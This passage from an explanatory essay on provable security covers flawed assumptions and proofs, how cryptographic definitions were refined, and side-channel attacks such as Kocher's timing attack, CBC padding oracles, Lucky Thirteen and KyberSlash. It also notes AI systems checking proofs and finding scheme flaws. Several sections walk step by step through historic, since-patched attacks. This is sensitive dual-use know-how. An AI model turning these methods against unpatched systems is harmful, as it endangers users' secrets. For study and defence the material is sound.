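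A correct security proof can rest on a false assumption. In 2013 Garg, Gentry and Halevi published the first construction of an approximate multilinear map, which allows a limited amount of algebra on hidden numbers. Other researchers quickly used such maps to design protocols that had seemed out of reach. One lets a large group agree on a secret key after each member sends a single message, and another scrambles a program so that it still runs but hides how it works. The security of these designs depended on new assumptions that few people had studied. Cryptanalysts showed that four proposed variants of the main assumption were false, and their attacks also broke several of the program-scrambling schemes. The reductions correctly showed that any attack on a scheme could be used to solve a particular problem, but they didn't provide security because that problem was easy.

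Koblitz and Menezes suggest one reason why bad assumptions survive. If a problem is of interest only because it appears in a security proof, solving it may not break the scheme. The designers can then publish a new proof based on a slightly different problem, so the cryptanalyst gains little. The original problem may therefore go unsolved for years only because few people tried. Solving the problem behind Goldwasser–Micali does break the scheme, because anyone who learns to recognise squares can read the ciphertexts.

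An assumption can also fail after years of scrutiny. In 2001, Claus Schnorr identified a problem that had to be hard for his blind signatures to be secure when many people used them at once, and in 2021 researchers found a polynomial-time algorithm for the cases that matter. The attack on HAWK described earlier is another example. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, HAWK depends on the hardness of the Lattice Isomorphism Problem, and the company's Mythos model found a symmetry that nobody had exploited before. Wikström (2019) says in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* that breaking one assumption gives people reason to trust the others less.

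### Proofs that were wrong

OAEP is a way of padding a message with random data before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994 with a security proof, and cryptographers widely believed it was secure against an adversary who could have other ciphertexts decrypted after seeing the target. To prove this, a reduction has to answer the adversary's decryption requests without the decryption key. The argument for OAEP was that anyone who produces a valid ciphertext must already know the message inside it, and that the reduction can find this message in the adversary's calls to the hash functions. Seven years later Victor Shoup pointed out a gap in this argument, which is that an adversary might alter the target ciphertext into another valid one without knowing what either contains, much as one can turn 24 into 67 in the Goldwasser–Micali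 example.

OAEP survived because other cryptographers found a proof that works for RSA in particular, although with a looser bound. OCB2, a scheme that both encrypts and authenticates messages, appeared in 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but in 2018 researchers published practical attacks on it. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major flawed proofs for protocols of practical importance and dozens of others. They blame the pressure to publish. Conferences have tight deadlines, and authors put their proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. In 2018 cryptographers posted 1,251 papers to the field's main preprint archive, about 24 a week, compared with fewer than four a week in 2002. Bellare and Rogaway themselves wrote that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable".

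An author can calculate the wrong security guarantee from a valid reduction. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for a close relative of HMAC, a popular method of authenticating messages. His reduction uses a pair of messages that certainly exists but that nobody has a feasible way to find, so the underlying hash component must resist even attacks that rely on such unobtainable information. Bellare estimated the component's strength from attacks that people could carry out, and concluded that with the hash function SHA-1 the method was safe for up to about 2^60 queries. When Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation with attacks that use unobtainable information, the guarantee fell to at most 2^30 queries, about a billion.

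### Goldreich's defence of rigour

Goldreich wrote his essay in reply to the 2004 critique. He argues that rigour matters more in cryptography than in any other field, because most fields study normal behaviour while cryptography studies adversaries. An attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for whatever the designer did not expect, so the designer's intuition about likely attacks is a poor guide. He thinks a designer can justify assumptions about an adversary's computing power, but not about its strategy.

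He also thinks the critics blame proofs for the faults of definitions. People proved things about encryption before the 1980s, but the statements they proved were not as good as later ones. Some proved that an attacker could not recover the key, for example, which does not stop the message itself from leaking. If an attacker breaks a scheme that satisfies a bad definition, he thinks the remedy is a better definition. Similarly, he thinks flawed proofs call for more careful proofs, since mistakes happen in every science. He also says that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than schemes with clear definitions and proofs, but he gives no figures.

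Koblitz and Menezes often dismiss counterexamples that seem contrived. Goldreich warns that what looks contrived now may later become a real attack, and his example, the chosen-ciphertext attack, is a strong one. He also objects to treating a scheme as secure because it differs only slightly from one with a proof. If the designer leaves out a step that the proof uses, nobody knows whether security depends on it.

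The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Goldreich also dislikes the phrase "provable security" and wants theorems to state the overhead of a reduction explicitly. Koblitz and Menezes accept that proofs impose discipline and rule out whole classes of attack, and that a designer who gets stuck on a proof may have found a real weakness. They object mostly to what cryptographers tell users, whereas Goldreich is defending a method of research. He is persuasive on why designers need definitions and proofs, but his reply does little to help a user decide whether to trust a particular forty-page proof. On that question the list of errors is hard to dismiss, since, as Koblitz and Menezes point out, if proofs are essential, mistakes in them matter.

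### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. EasyCrypt is designed for proofs about security games, and Lean is a general-purpose system that mathematicians also use. If the checker works properly, it will reject any argument with a gap like the one in the original security proof of OAEP.

Until recently, few cryptographers could spare the time for a machine-checked proof. A proof of ChaCha20-Poly1305, which protects much web traffic, took experts several months. A proof of ML-KEM, a recent encryption standard, took more than ten experts a year or two. In 2019 Koblitz and Menezes doubted whether machine-checked proofs would ever take less human effort than well-written ordinary ones.

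AI agents can now write machine-checked security proofs. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent splits a theorem into intermediate games and smaller lemmas, and other agents try to prove each lemma in EasyCrypt. When an attempt fails, the first agent revises its plan, as it did for about a fifth of the lemmas in the ChaCha20-Poly1305 proof. The system completed that proof in 5 hours for about $420. *CatCrypt* (Spitters, 2026) reports that one researcher, working with AI, produced machine-checked security theorems for 172 protocols and constructions in two months. The agents' mistakes don't invalidate a finished proof, because the checker accepts only valid steps, but some trust in the checker remains necessary. *VCVio* (Tuma, Dao and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce that trust by building game-based proofs on Lean's small core, which is easier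 to audit than a specialised tool.

AI systems also find errors in ordinary proofs. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced a long-sought way to produce short proofs of arbitrary computations, based on a well-studied lattice assumption. They withdrew the main claim within days (Mohnblatt, *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, 2026). Google's Gemini model had found a mismatch between a definition in the paper and the construction that was supposed to satisfy it. Both researchers accepted the error as significant (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, 2026).

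*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) reports an error with worse consequences in KINDI, a scheme submitted to the US competition for quantum-resistant encryption. Similar schemes usually re-encrypt the decrypted message and compare the result with the ciphertext received, so that they can reject altered ciphertexts. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time because they had a lemma that only one ciphertext could decrypt to any given key. The lemma is false, and a proof assistant would not have accepted it. Slightly altered ciphertexts can give the same key, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 used this to recover the secret key with a chosen-ciphertext attack.

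A proof assistant checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it cannot check whether the assumptions are true. It would have accepted the theorems about multilinear maps if their reductions were valid. If somebody found a fast way to recognise squares, a machine-checked proof for Goldwasser–Micali would remain correct, but the scheme would be useless. Similarly, if a protocol fails to check Bob's public key but its formal description states that he always sends a valid one, the proof assistant would accept the proof even though a real attacker could send an invalid key.

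People therefore still have to supply the definitions and assumptions. In ShannonProver, a human expert writes the scheme, the security definitions and the assumptions, and the agents may not change them. For alignment, proofs that are easy to produce will be of little use until somebody has defined a property worth proving.

Checking what people have written also takes a lot of work, and mistakes still get through. Spitters compared all of CatCrypt's bounds with published sources and still planned months of further auditing. The company Succinct had Anthropic's Claude write Lean proofs for a cryptographic protocol, and Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that people may have to read a thousand lines of definitions and theorem statements for a full protocol. That is still much easier than checking every argument in the original paper. Symbolic Software (2026),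 a company in a public dispute with the developer Cryspen, examined Cryspen's formally verified cryptographic library and reported that the specification of one step of ML-KEM was wrong.

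## How cryptographers find, test and repair definitions

A proof assistant cannot check whether a definition expresses what people want. Cryptographers can test a proposed definition by looking for a useless scheme that meets it. Albrecht does this for block ciphers in the lecture slides *Definitions!*. As with encryption, requiring that an attacker cannot learn the key or the whole input is not enough, because a cipher that scrambles the first half of the input and copies the second half meets both requirements. Requiring that the attacker learn nothing except the input's length is too strict, because a block cipher always gives the same output for the same input. If Alice sends the same encrypted reply to "Do you like pizza?" and to a question about committing crimes, an eavesdropper knows that her answers match. Cryptographers settled on a less obvious definition, which requires that nobody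 can tell the cipher from a random scrambling rule.

Researchers could test a definition of alignment the same way, by looking for a system that meets it but that nobody would call aligned. In cryptography, finding a fault this way has sometimes taken decades.

### Authenticated encryption

People often want a message to be both private and authentic, so that nobody else can read it and the recipient can detect any change. Engineers had worked on this for decades before anyone defined the combined goal in 2000. Rogaway thinks the main reason for the delay is that nobody noticed there was anything to define. Cryptographers already had definitions of privacy for encryption and of authenticity for tags, which are short strings computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who wanted both properties could use both tools.

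Encryption and authentication tags can be combined in several ways, and some fail. A secure tag has to be hard to forge, but it doesn't have to hide anything about the message. Many methods always give the same tag for the same message. If a sender encrypts a message and attaches such a tag, computed from the message itself, an eavesdropper can see when she repeats a message, even if the encryption alone would have hidden the repetition. Computing the tag from the ciphertext avoids this leak. But without a definition of the combined goal, nobody could prove which combinations achieved it.

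The definition treats the combination as a single object. Encryption takes a key, a message and a nonce, which is a value such as a counter that the sender never uses twice. Decryption returns either the message or a rejection. The adversary can enter either of two contests, and its score is its advantage:

- In the privacy contest, the adversary submits messages and nonces of its choice, without repeating a nonce. In Game 1 it receives real ciphertexts, and in Game 0 it receives random strings of the same length. It has to tell which game it is in.
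- In the authenticity contest, the adversary always receives real ciphertexts. It then outputs a nonce and a ciphertext of its own. Its score is the probability that decryption accepts them, not counting any pair that the challenger gave it.

Without the last condition, the adversary could win trivially by submitting a genuine ciphertext as a forgery. Albrecht sketches a proof that a scheme that resists both kinds of adversary also resists chosen-ciphertext attacks. If the adversary asks for the decryption of a ciphertext it was given, the game either refuses or returns a message the adversary already knows. Any other ciphertext it submits will almost certainly be a failed forgery, which the game will reject.

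Soon after the definition appeared, Charanjit Jutla designed a scheme that provides both properties with little more computation than encryption alone. In the summer of 2001 the US National Security Agency proposed a variant called dual counter mode. Barreto (2001) reports in *NSA's new mode of operation broken in less than 24 hours* that it had taken 18 months to develop. Rogaway broke it in less than a day and showed how in comments of 4 August, which circulated with a reply by Wagner (2001) in the same discussion.

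Dual counter mode masks each block of the message with a secret offset, encrypts the result with a block cipher, and masks the output with the same offset. If P is the first block, y is its offset and E is the cipher under the secret key, the first block of ciphertext is

C = E(P ⊕ y) ⊕ y,

where ⊕ means flipping the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1. The offset depends on the nonce. For half of all keys, changing the nonce from 0 to 1 changes y to y ⊕ 2, which flips a single known bit. The adversary therefore asks for the encryption of 0 with nonce 0 and of 2 with nonce 1. The second ciphertext begins with

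E(2 ⊕ y ⊕ 2) ⊕ y ⊕ 2 = E(y) ⊕ y ⊕ 2,

because the two 2s inside the brackets cancel. The first ciphertext begins with E(y) ⊕ y, so the two blocks differ in exactly one bit. Two random 128-bit blocks would differ in that way with probability 2^−128. An adversary that checks for this has an advantage of about 1/2 in the privacy contest after only two requests. Rogaway also found that, for at least one key in sixteen, two requests reveal the secret behind all the offsets, which makes forgery easy.

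Pompiliu Donescu, Virgil Gligor and David Wagner independently broke the mode and concluded that no easy change would make it both secure and as fast as intended. The agency withdrew it on 9 August. Rogaway believes the outsiders succeeded because they understood the definition. The definition lets the adversary choose the nonces, so an attacker who has read it will naturally try two related ones. He says that whoever first defines a complicated goal usually breaks every existing protocol for it without much effort. This is one participant's explanation. A definition does not guarantee that anyone will find an attack quickly. OCB2, the international standard with the faulty proof, was also an authenticated encryption scheme, and it went unbroken for 14 years.

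### Session keys

To communicate securely, two computers usually agree on a temporary key, called a session key. When Rogaway worked at IBM, the security architects there were interested in Kerberos, a system that distributes such keys, but none could adequately explain to him what problem it solved. He decided to assume that there was one, and he and Bellare published a first definition in 1993 and another in 1995.

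Informally, the goal is that only the two parties should know the key. The formal model assumes that the adversary controls the whole network. Each party can take part in many conversations at once, and the model treats its side of each one as a separate instance. The adversary can make four kinds of query:

- **Send** delivers any message to any instance and returns the reply, so the adversary can alter, delay, replay or invent messages.
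- **Reveal** returns the session key that an instance has accepted. Losing one session key should not endanger other sessions.
- **Corrupt** gives the adversary a party's long-term keys and private data, and lets it replace the keys.
- **Test** returns either an instance's real session key or a random one, and the adversary has to say which.

Without further rules, every protocol would fail, because the adversary could reveal an instance's key, test the same instance and compare the answers. To exclude this and similar attacks, the definition counts a Test query only if the instance is "fresh", meaning that the adversary has not revealed its key or its partner's and has not corrupted either party. Rogaway describes this as a common pattern, in which the designer of a definition writes down what no scheme can prevent and then requires that the adversary achieve nothing significant beyond it.

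A definition can easily exclude too many attacks. Koblitz and Menezes discuss an attack that Ran Canetti and Hugo Krawczyk's later, widely accepted definition leaves out. Chris steals Alice's long-term key and uses it to impersonate Bob when talking to Alice. Bob's key is still safe, so a protocol can prevent this. Some do, but others that meet the definition do not. Rogaway's freshness condition excludes the same attack. Once the adversary has corrupted Alice, none of her instances is fresh, so fooling her does not count as a successful attack.

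Charles Rackoff found a different mistake soon after the 1995 paper appeared. Bellare and Rogaway had required the Test query to be the adversary's last, and Rackoff gave an example of a protocol that met this definition but was unsafe for some applications that would use the key. This can happen when a party that receives a message containing its own session key replies "correct". The reply is harmless before the Test query, because the adversary has no realistic chance of guessing the key. But if Alice later uses the key as a one-time pad to send "yes" or "no", padded to the same length, the adversary can work out from the ciphertext which key would go with "yes", send that key to Alice and see whether she confirms it. Removing the restriction fixed the definition, because an adversary that can keep making queries after Test can use the same trick to win the game.

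The rule for deciding which instances are partners took longer to settle. The 1993 version compared the messages that two instances had sent and received. This worked, but Rogaway thought it focused on something irrelevant. The 1995 version required only that some function exist that could pair up instances from a record of all the messages. He regretted this almost immediately, because it was hard to explain and use. In discussions that year, he, Bellare, Rackoff and Erez Petrank came up with explicit session identifiers, which a paper adopted in 2000. Partners now had to share an identifier that no other instance had. In 2004 other researchers were still publishing criticisms of the 1995 rule.

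### Claiming someone else's signature

Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest proposed the standard definition of a secure digital signature in 1984. The adversary receives a public key and can have any messages it chooses signed. It wins if it produces a valid signature under that key on a message it has not had signed. According to Koblitz and Menezes, people then thought of digital signatures as improved handwritten ones, and nobody had a motive to claim another person's handwritten signature. The definition therefore does not cover an adversary who uses its own key.

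Koblitz and Menezes imagine an online lottery in which players sign their chosen numbers. Alice's number wins, but before she collects the prize, Bob creates a key pair under which her signature is also valid for that number. If he gets his public key certified in time, he can claim her winnings. He has not forged anything under Alice's key, so the signature scheme still meets the standard definition. Cryptographers had described such attacks, called duplicate-signature key selection attacks, by 1999. In 2005 Pornin and Stern defined the missing property, exclusive ownership, which requires that a signature be valid under only one public key, but the standard definition did not change.

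In 2015 the same gap nearly affected Let's Encrypt, a service that issues the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. To prove control of a domain under its draft protocol, an applicant signed a statement with her account key, published the signature in the domain's public records and sent the signed statement to the server. The server checked that the signature was valid and matched the published one. Ayer (2015) explained in *Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04* that the designers had wrongly assumed that a signature identifies one key and one message. An attacker could take a signature that the real owner had already published and create an account key that made it valid for the attacker's own statement.

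With RSA this takes one subtraction. The public key is a pair of numbers, e and n. To verify a signature s on a message m, the server raises s to the power e, divides by n and checks that the remainder is m. (In practice, m is a padded hash of the message.) The attacker sets e = 1 and n = s − m. If the published signature is 90 and the attacker's message is 25, then n is 65. Dividing 90 by 65 leaves 25, so the signature is valid. An exponent of 1 has no real use, but the RSA software for Go, the language the Let's Encrypt server was written in, accepted it. In a later account, *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015), Ayer notes that a more elaborate method produces keys that any RSA software would accept.

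Ayer reported the problem on 11 August 2015. Browsers did not yet trust Let's Encrypt's certificates, so no websites were at risk. Let's Encrypt soon blocked the attack by stopping applicants from changing keys partway through, and it disabled the old procedure on 19 November. In the new procedure, applicants publish a hash of the account key, which does identify the key. The engineers repaired the protocol instead of the definition, 31 years after the original definition and 16 years after cryptographers had described this kind of attack.

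Cremers, Düzlü and colleagues (2021), in *BUFFing signature schemes beyond unforgeability and the case of post-quantum signatures*, argued that signature schemes should provide such guarantees themselves, so that protocol designers can safely rely on them. They proposed signing a hash of the public key and the message, and attaching that hash to the signature. They also gave the first cryptographic definition of another property, non-resignability, which means that someone who sees a signature on an unknown message cannot produce a signature on the same message under a different key.

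Their definition turned out to be almost impossible to meet. It gave the adversary a hint about the message, because a real attacker might know something about it, and required only that the hint leave the message hard to guess. Don, Fehr and colleagues pointed out in *On the (In)Security of the BUFF Transform* that the hint could be a signature on the message under the adversary's own key, so the adversary could win by returning the hint. Nobody had thought to exclude this trivial win, but it has no direct practical effect because real attackers rarely get to choose their hints.

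Cremers and colleagues responded by banning any hint related to the message, but their new proof relied on a false assumption about hash functions. In *Hide-and-Seek and the Non-Resignability of the BUFF Transform*, Don and colleagues allowed hints again, as long as whoever computes them has no access to the hash function. They proved that the original construction meets this version of the definition if the hash function behaves like a perfectly random one. But real hash functions process their input in stages, and in *Sandwich BUFF* (2025), Fehr, Huang and Kastner found a simple attack that uses a value leaked from an intermediate stage. They proved that a slightly modified construction is secure against it. These repairs took four years, and each began when somebody checked the previous attempt.

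### What makes a definition good

Rogaway judges a definition mainly by how many people and papers use it, and whether they have interesting things to say with it. People can therefore judge a definition properly only in retrospect. He also thinks that choices without a strong intuition behind them are usually wrong, as with the 1995 rule for partners. A good definition should also be robust, by which he means that its central idea survives changes to the details. Those changes can still matter, since allowing queries after Test changed which protocols count as secure. But the central idea, that an adversary should not be able to tell a real session key from a random one, survived every repair. Rogaway expects first versions of complex definitions to contain mistakes, and doesn't think this greatly reduces their value.

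Use by others is an imperfect measure of a definition's quality. Cryptographers relied on the 1984 signature definition for decades, although it did not cover Bob's attack. Rogaway himself considers entity authentication, in which Alice learns only that Bob was there a moment ago, a popular but nearly pointless goal. Koblitz and Menezes (2013), in *Another look at security definitions*, found that even logically elegant definitions fail to account for many types of attack. But use does help to expose mistakes. The problems that Rackoff and Ayer found both appeared when somebody put a scheme that met its definition inside a larger system. Rackoff's example concerned applications that would use the session key, and Ayer found his attack in a protocol built on signatures.

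Some cryptographers have tried to avoid inventing a new game for each goal. In a general framework developed by Canetti, and in a similar one by other researchers, the designer describes an ideal protocol for the task, and a real protocol is secure if it is at least as secure as the ideal one. For an election, the ideal might be a trusted official who collects the votes and announces the result. In 2004 Rogaway called this probably the most important work on definitions then under way, but he doubted that an ideal protocol could express everything that matters. For example, he questioned whether the description of an ideal election would capture the requirement that voters be unable to prove how they voted, since voters who can prove it could be bribed or threatened.

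## Side-channel attacks on systems with correct proofs

In the security games described so far, the adversary learns only the challenger's answers to its requests. A real device can also leak information through the time it takes to compute an answer, the power it draws and the way it rejects bad input. Cryptographers call these leaks side channels. An attacker who uses one can sometimes recover the key of a scheme whose security proof is correct, because the proof covers only adversaries who see inputs and outputs.

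### Kocher's timing attack

RSA and Diffie–Hellman key agreement both require a device to raise a number y to a secret power x and find the remainder on division by n. Paul Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996) considers a simple way of doing this. The device starts with 1 and works through the binary digits of x from the left. At each digit it multiplies by y if the digit is 1 and skips the multiplication if it is 0. It then squares the result and moves on. For x = 13, which is 1101 in binary, the steps are:

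| Digit | Multiply by y? | Result | Squared for the next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | y | y² |
| 1 | yes | y³ | y⁶ |
| 0 | no | y⁶ | y¹² |
| 1 | yes | y¹³ | |

Each 1 in the key requires an extra multiplication, so the total time depends on how many 1s there are. Kocher showed that an attacker can use timing to find every digit, not just the number of 1s. The time a multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved, and the attacker knows y, which might be a ciphertext sent to the device. If the attacker has already worked out that the first two digits are 1s, they can compute y⁶ and predict how long the device would need to multiply it by y. If the whole computation is ever fast for a y that would make this multiplication very slow, the device must have skipped it, and the third digit is 0.

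Timing differences are too small to spot in one measurement, so the attacker uses statistics. Kocher tested this with a common cryptographic library on a 120 MHz Pentium. A multiplication took about 1,168 microseconds, with a standard deviation of 12, and the whole computation took about 0.42 seconds. The library processed a 256-bit key two bits at a time, in 128 rounds. For each guess about a round, the attacker subtracts the time that round should have taken from every measured total. If 127 rounds are left to find, the totals have a variance of 127 units, where one unit is the variance of a single round. A correct guess removes that round's variance and leaves 126 units, while a wrong guess subtracts an unrelated number and raises the variance to 128. Kocher calculated that 250 measurements would identify the better of two guesses 84% of the time, and in his trials they did so 88% of the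 time. After a wrong guess, later guesses stop reducing the variance, so the attacker can detect the error and go back.

Random delays give little protection because an attacker can average them out. In Kocher's example, delays with a standard deviation of one second raise the number of measurements needed from 1,000 to 10 million, but they also slow every operation by several seconds. He preferred blinding, in which the device multiplies the input y by a secret random number before the computation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which number the device is working on, so they can't predict its timings. Kocher noted that even blinding does not provably prevent timing attacks.

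### Decrypting a message one byte at a time

Error messages can be a side channel too. In the usual game for chosen-ciphertext attacks, the adversary may submit invalid ciphertexts, but it learns only that decryption rejected them. Koblitz and Menezes describe how James Manger attacked RSA with OAEP padding in 2001 by using extra information about the rejection, such as the wording of the error message or the time it took to arrive. The following year, Vaudenay's *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* showed that a similar attack works on encryption with a shared key.

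AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time. To encrypt a longer message, many systems used cipher block chaining, or CBC, which combines each block of the message, P_j, with the previous block of ciphertext before encrypting it:

C_j = E(P_j ⊕ C_{j−1}).

The recipient decrypts each block and XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block, so P_j = D(C_j) ⊕ C_{j−1}. Few messages fill a whole number of blocks, so the sender adds padding. In the scheme Vaudenay studied, the value of each padding byte is the number of padding bytes added, so two bytes of padding both have the value 2. The recipient checks that the padding has this form.

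An attacker who can find out whether a ciphertext passed that check can read any block C_j:

1. The attacker sends a block R of their own, followed by C_j. The recipient decrypts the second block to D(C_j) ⊕ R.
2. The attacker tries different values for the last byte of R until the recipient accepts the padding, which normally means that the decrypted block ends in 1. If this happens when the byte is 60, the last byte of D(C_j) is 60 ⊕ 1 = 61.
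3. The attacker combines 61 with the last byte of the real previous block, which they have intercepted. If that byte is 78, the last byte of the message block is 61 ⊕ 78 = 115, the code for the letter "s".
4. The attacker changes the last byte of R to 61 ⊕ 2 = 63, so that the decrypted block will end in 2. They then vary the second-last byte until the recipient accepts the padding again, which means that the block ends in 2, 2. The remaining bytes follow in the same way.

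(In step 2 the block might happen to end in 2, 2 instead of 1. The attacker can rule this out by changing the second-last byte and checking that the recipient still accepts.)

Each byte takes at most 256 guesses, so a 16-byte block takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096, and on average about half that. If all 16 bytes had to be guessed at once, there would be 256^16 = 2^128 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^38. An exhaustive search of 128-bit AES would have to cover the same number of keys. The attack needs far fewer guesses because the recipient confirms each byte separately.

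In a padding oracle attack, the attacker never learns the key or finds a weakness in the cipher. Vaudenay showed that even a variant of CBC with a security proof was vulnerable to this attack. He saw no contradiction, because the proof's security model did not allow the adversary to learn whether the padding was valid.

### Proofs and attacks on TLS

TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, and its predecessor SSL both used CBC. The sender computed an authentication tag, attached it to the message, added padding and encrypted everything. In *The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications*, Krawczyk (2001) showed that computing the tag before encrypting can fail badly with some encryption methods, even one with perfect secrecy, but proved that it is secure with CBC. He concluded that existing SSL implementations that used CBC were safe, but warned that apparently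 harmless changes to the encryption could make them insecure.

Krawczyk's model left out padding, which Vaudenay's attack exploited. The model covered only messages that filled whole blocks, with a tag that filled exactly one more, and *Tag Size Does Matter* (Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2011) points out that this case does not arise in TLS. TLS did seem to have some protection against the attack, because the server encrypted its error messages and ended the session after any error, so the attacker's next attempt would be against a new key.

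Canvel, Hiltgen and colleagues got around both obstacles in *Password Interception in a SSL/TLS Channel* (2003). A server that found bad padding stopped at once, but one that found valid padding went on to check the tag, which took longer, so the attacker could time the reply instead of reading it. They widened the gap by sending the longest ciphertexts that TLS allowed, and the average reply then took 23.6 milliseconds with valid padding and 21.6 without. Because each session broke after a failed guess, they targeted an email password, which the user's software sent again each time it reconnected. Microsoft's Outlook Express checked for mail every five minutes by default and logged in separately for each folder, so a user with five folders gave the attacker 60 sessions an hour. With a dictionary of likely passwords, 166 sessions gave a 50% chance of finding an eight-character password. If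 the same user had set the program to check every minute, those sessions would take about half an hour.

TLS 1.1, published in 2006, called for servers to check a message's tag even when the padding was wrong. Because a server cannot tell where the message ends in that case, the standard recommended proceeding as if there were no padding. The standard acknowledged that this left a small timing difference, which depended on the length of the message, but described it as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

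The 2011 paper gave a proof that did include the padding. While working out exactly when TLS was secure, Paterson and his co-authors also found an attack on a planned extension with shorter tags. An attacker could distinguish an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO" even if the sender had padded both to the same length. The researchers knew of no vulnerable software yet, so designers had a chance to fix the problem before anyone could exploit it. For the longer tags in normal use, they proved that TLS was secure provided that servers reported all errors with the same content and timing.

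Two years later Paterson helped to show that real servers did not meet this condition. AlFardan and Paterson, in *Lucky Thirteen* (2013), exploited the small timing difference that the standard had dismissed. The server computes the tag with a hash function that processes data in 64-byte pieces, so one extra byte can require a whole extra step. The tag covers the message and 13 bytes of header. Suppose the attacker sends a ciphertext that decrypts to 64 bytes, of which the server takes 20 to be the tag:

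| End of the decrypted data | Bytes that the tag covers | Hash steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two bytes of valid padding | 13 + 42 = 55 | 4 |
| One byte of valid padding | 13 + 43 = 56 | 5 |
| Invalid padding | 13 + 44 = 57 | 5 |

The extra step takes a few hundred processor cycles. Another group had noticed the same timing difference but judged it too small to measure over a network. AlFardan and Paterson measured it from the same local network as the server by repeating each test many times to average out the noise. The attacker has to guess two bytes at once to get the faster reply, so there are up to 65,536 combinations to test, and recovering a block took about 2^23 (8 million) sessions. They estimated that an attacker who could also run malicious code in the victim's browser would need about 8,000 sessions per byte to recover a login cookie.

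Most major TLS libraries released patches in early 2013, but AlFardan and Paterson advised users to switch from CBC to dedicated authenticated-encryption modes in the long run. At the time, only about 11% of surveyed websites supported TLS 1.2, the first version to offer these modes. TLS 1.3, released in 2018, dropped CBC in favour of them.

Koblitz and Menezes see this history as a repeating cycle in which somebody proves a protocol secure in a model, an attacker uses a detail that the model leaves out, and designers change both the protocol and the model. That is accurate, but there was also progress. In 2003 an attacker needed about 4,000 sessions to have an even chance of recovering a random eight-byte block, compared with 8 million for a 16-byte block in 2013. The later proof also stated the condition that the attack would violate, so developers knew what their software had to satisfy.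 The proof could not show whether the software satisfied it, because that depended on how long particular programs took to run.

### Putting leakage into the definition

One response is to change the game so that the adversary receives some secret information directly. Koblitz and Menezes write that side-channel attacks had been important since at least the 1940s, but that nobody seriously tried to model them until the 2000s. In a typical version of the best-known model, leakage resilience, the adversary can choose any functions of the secret key and receive their values, as long as the answers total no more than a fixed number of bits. For a 2,000-bit key, the limit might be 1,000 bits. Without a limit, the adversary could ask for the whole key. A scheme is secure if the adversary still cannot win the original game.

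This definition is attractive because it does not depend on how the information escapes. Timing, power use, radio emissions and measurements nobody has invented yet all count as functions of the key. But a scheme that remains secure after half its key has leaked is usually slower and more complicated.

Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can certify the limit on leakage. How much a device leaks depends on how its manufacturer built it, how close the attacker can get and how the rest of the system works, none of which the theorem covers. Repeated measurements make the problem worse, because a device that leaked a hundredth of a bit each time it used its key would have leaked 1,000 bits after 100,000 uses. Some versions of the model let the device refresh its key and limit the leakage in each period, but somebody still has to show that a particular chip stays within that limit. Koblitz and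 Menezes also warn that a more complicated scheme gives attackers more places to look and makes practical protections harder to add. They consider it hopeless to model every side channel and recommend dealing with each one separately. Much the same objection would apply to an alignment guarantee that assumed a limit on how much misbehaviour testers had missed.

### Constant-time programs

Constant-time programming deals only with timing, but a programmer can check whether a program meets its requirements. Secret values must not affect which instructions the program executes or which memory addresses it uses, and they must not reach any instruction whose speed depends on its inputs. Under these rules, the loop that Kocher attacked would multiply by y at every digit and then use arithmetic to keep or discard the result. Kocher warned that this change is not enough by itself, because an attacker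 can still use variations in how long the squarings and later steps take. Each multiplication and squaring must also take a fixed time.

Even careful programmers can miss a leak. Kyber, a method of agreeing on keys that cryptographers expect to resist quantum computers, became the standard ML-KEM. Its official reference code avoided secret-dependent branches and memory addresses. In December 2023, Bernstein pointed out in a mailing-list message, *variable-time Kyber ref software*, that the code still divided a secret number by 3,329. He compared the likely variation in timing with the Lucky Thirteen attack. To recover each bit of a message, the code doubles a number, adds 1,664, divides by 3,329 and keeps the last bit of the whole part. For example, 100 gives 1,864 ÷ 3,329, which rounds down to 0, while 1,700 gives 5,064 ÷ 3,329, which rounds down to 1.

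A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, usually replaces division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so a programmer who checked the compiled code might see nothing wrong. But when set to make the program as small as possible, as is common for small devices, the compiler may use the processor's division instruction, which takes longer for some numbers than for others. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates how to recover secret keys from this timing difference. On a Raspberry Pi 2, the attack succeeded in all ten attempts, each within two to four hours.

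They also found a second leak, in the re-encryption check that detects altered ciphertexts. Encryption normally produces a public ciphertext, so a leak about it does no harm. During the check, however, a leak from the same calculation reveals whether a specially chosen ciphertext decrypted to the message the attacker expected, and enough of these results reveal the key. On a small processor, this attack took less than four minutes and again succeeded ten times out of ten. Koblitz and Menezes had warned that changes made for the sake of a proof can open new side channels, but leaving out this check would have been worse, as the attack on KINDI showed.

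Developers quickly fixed the affected libraries. Bernstein and colleagues also adapted a testing tool to detect variable-time instructions that operate on secrets, and ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations, where it found other potential leaks. Unlike such a tool, which checks only the runs that somebody tries, a proof can cover every run, and if it covers the compiled program, the compiler cannot invalidate it. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) gives machine-checked proofs of this kind for several core cryptographic routines, from source code down to machine code.

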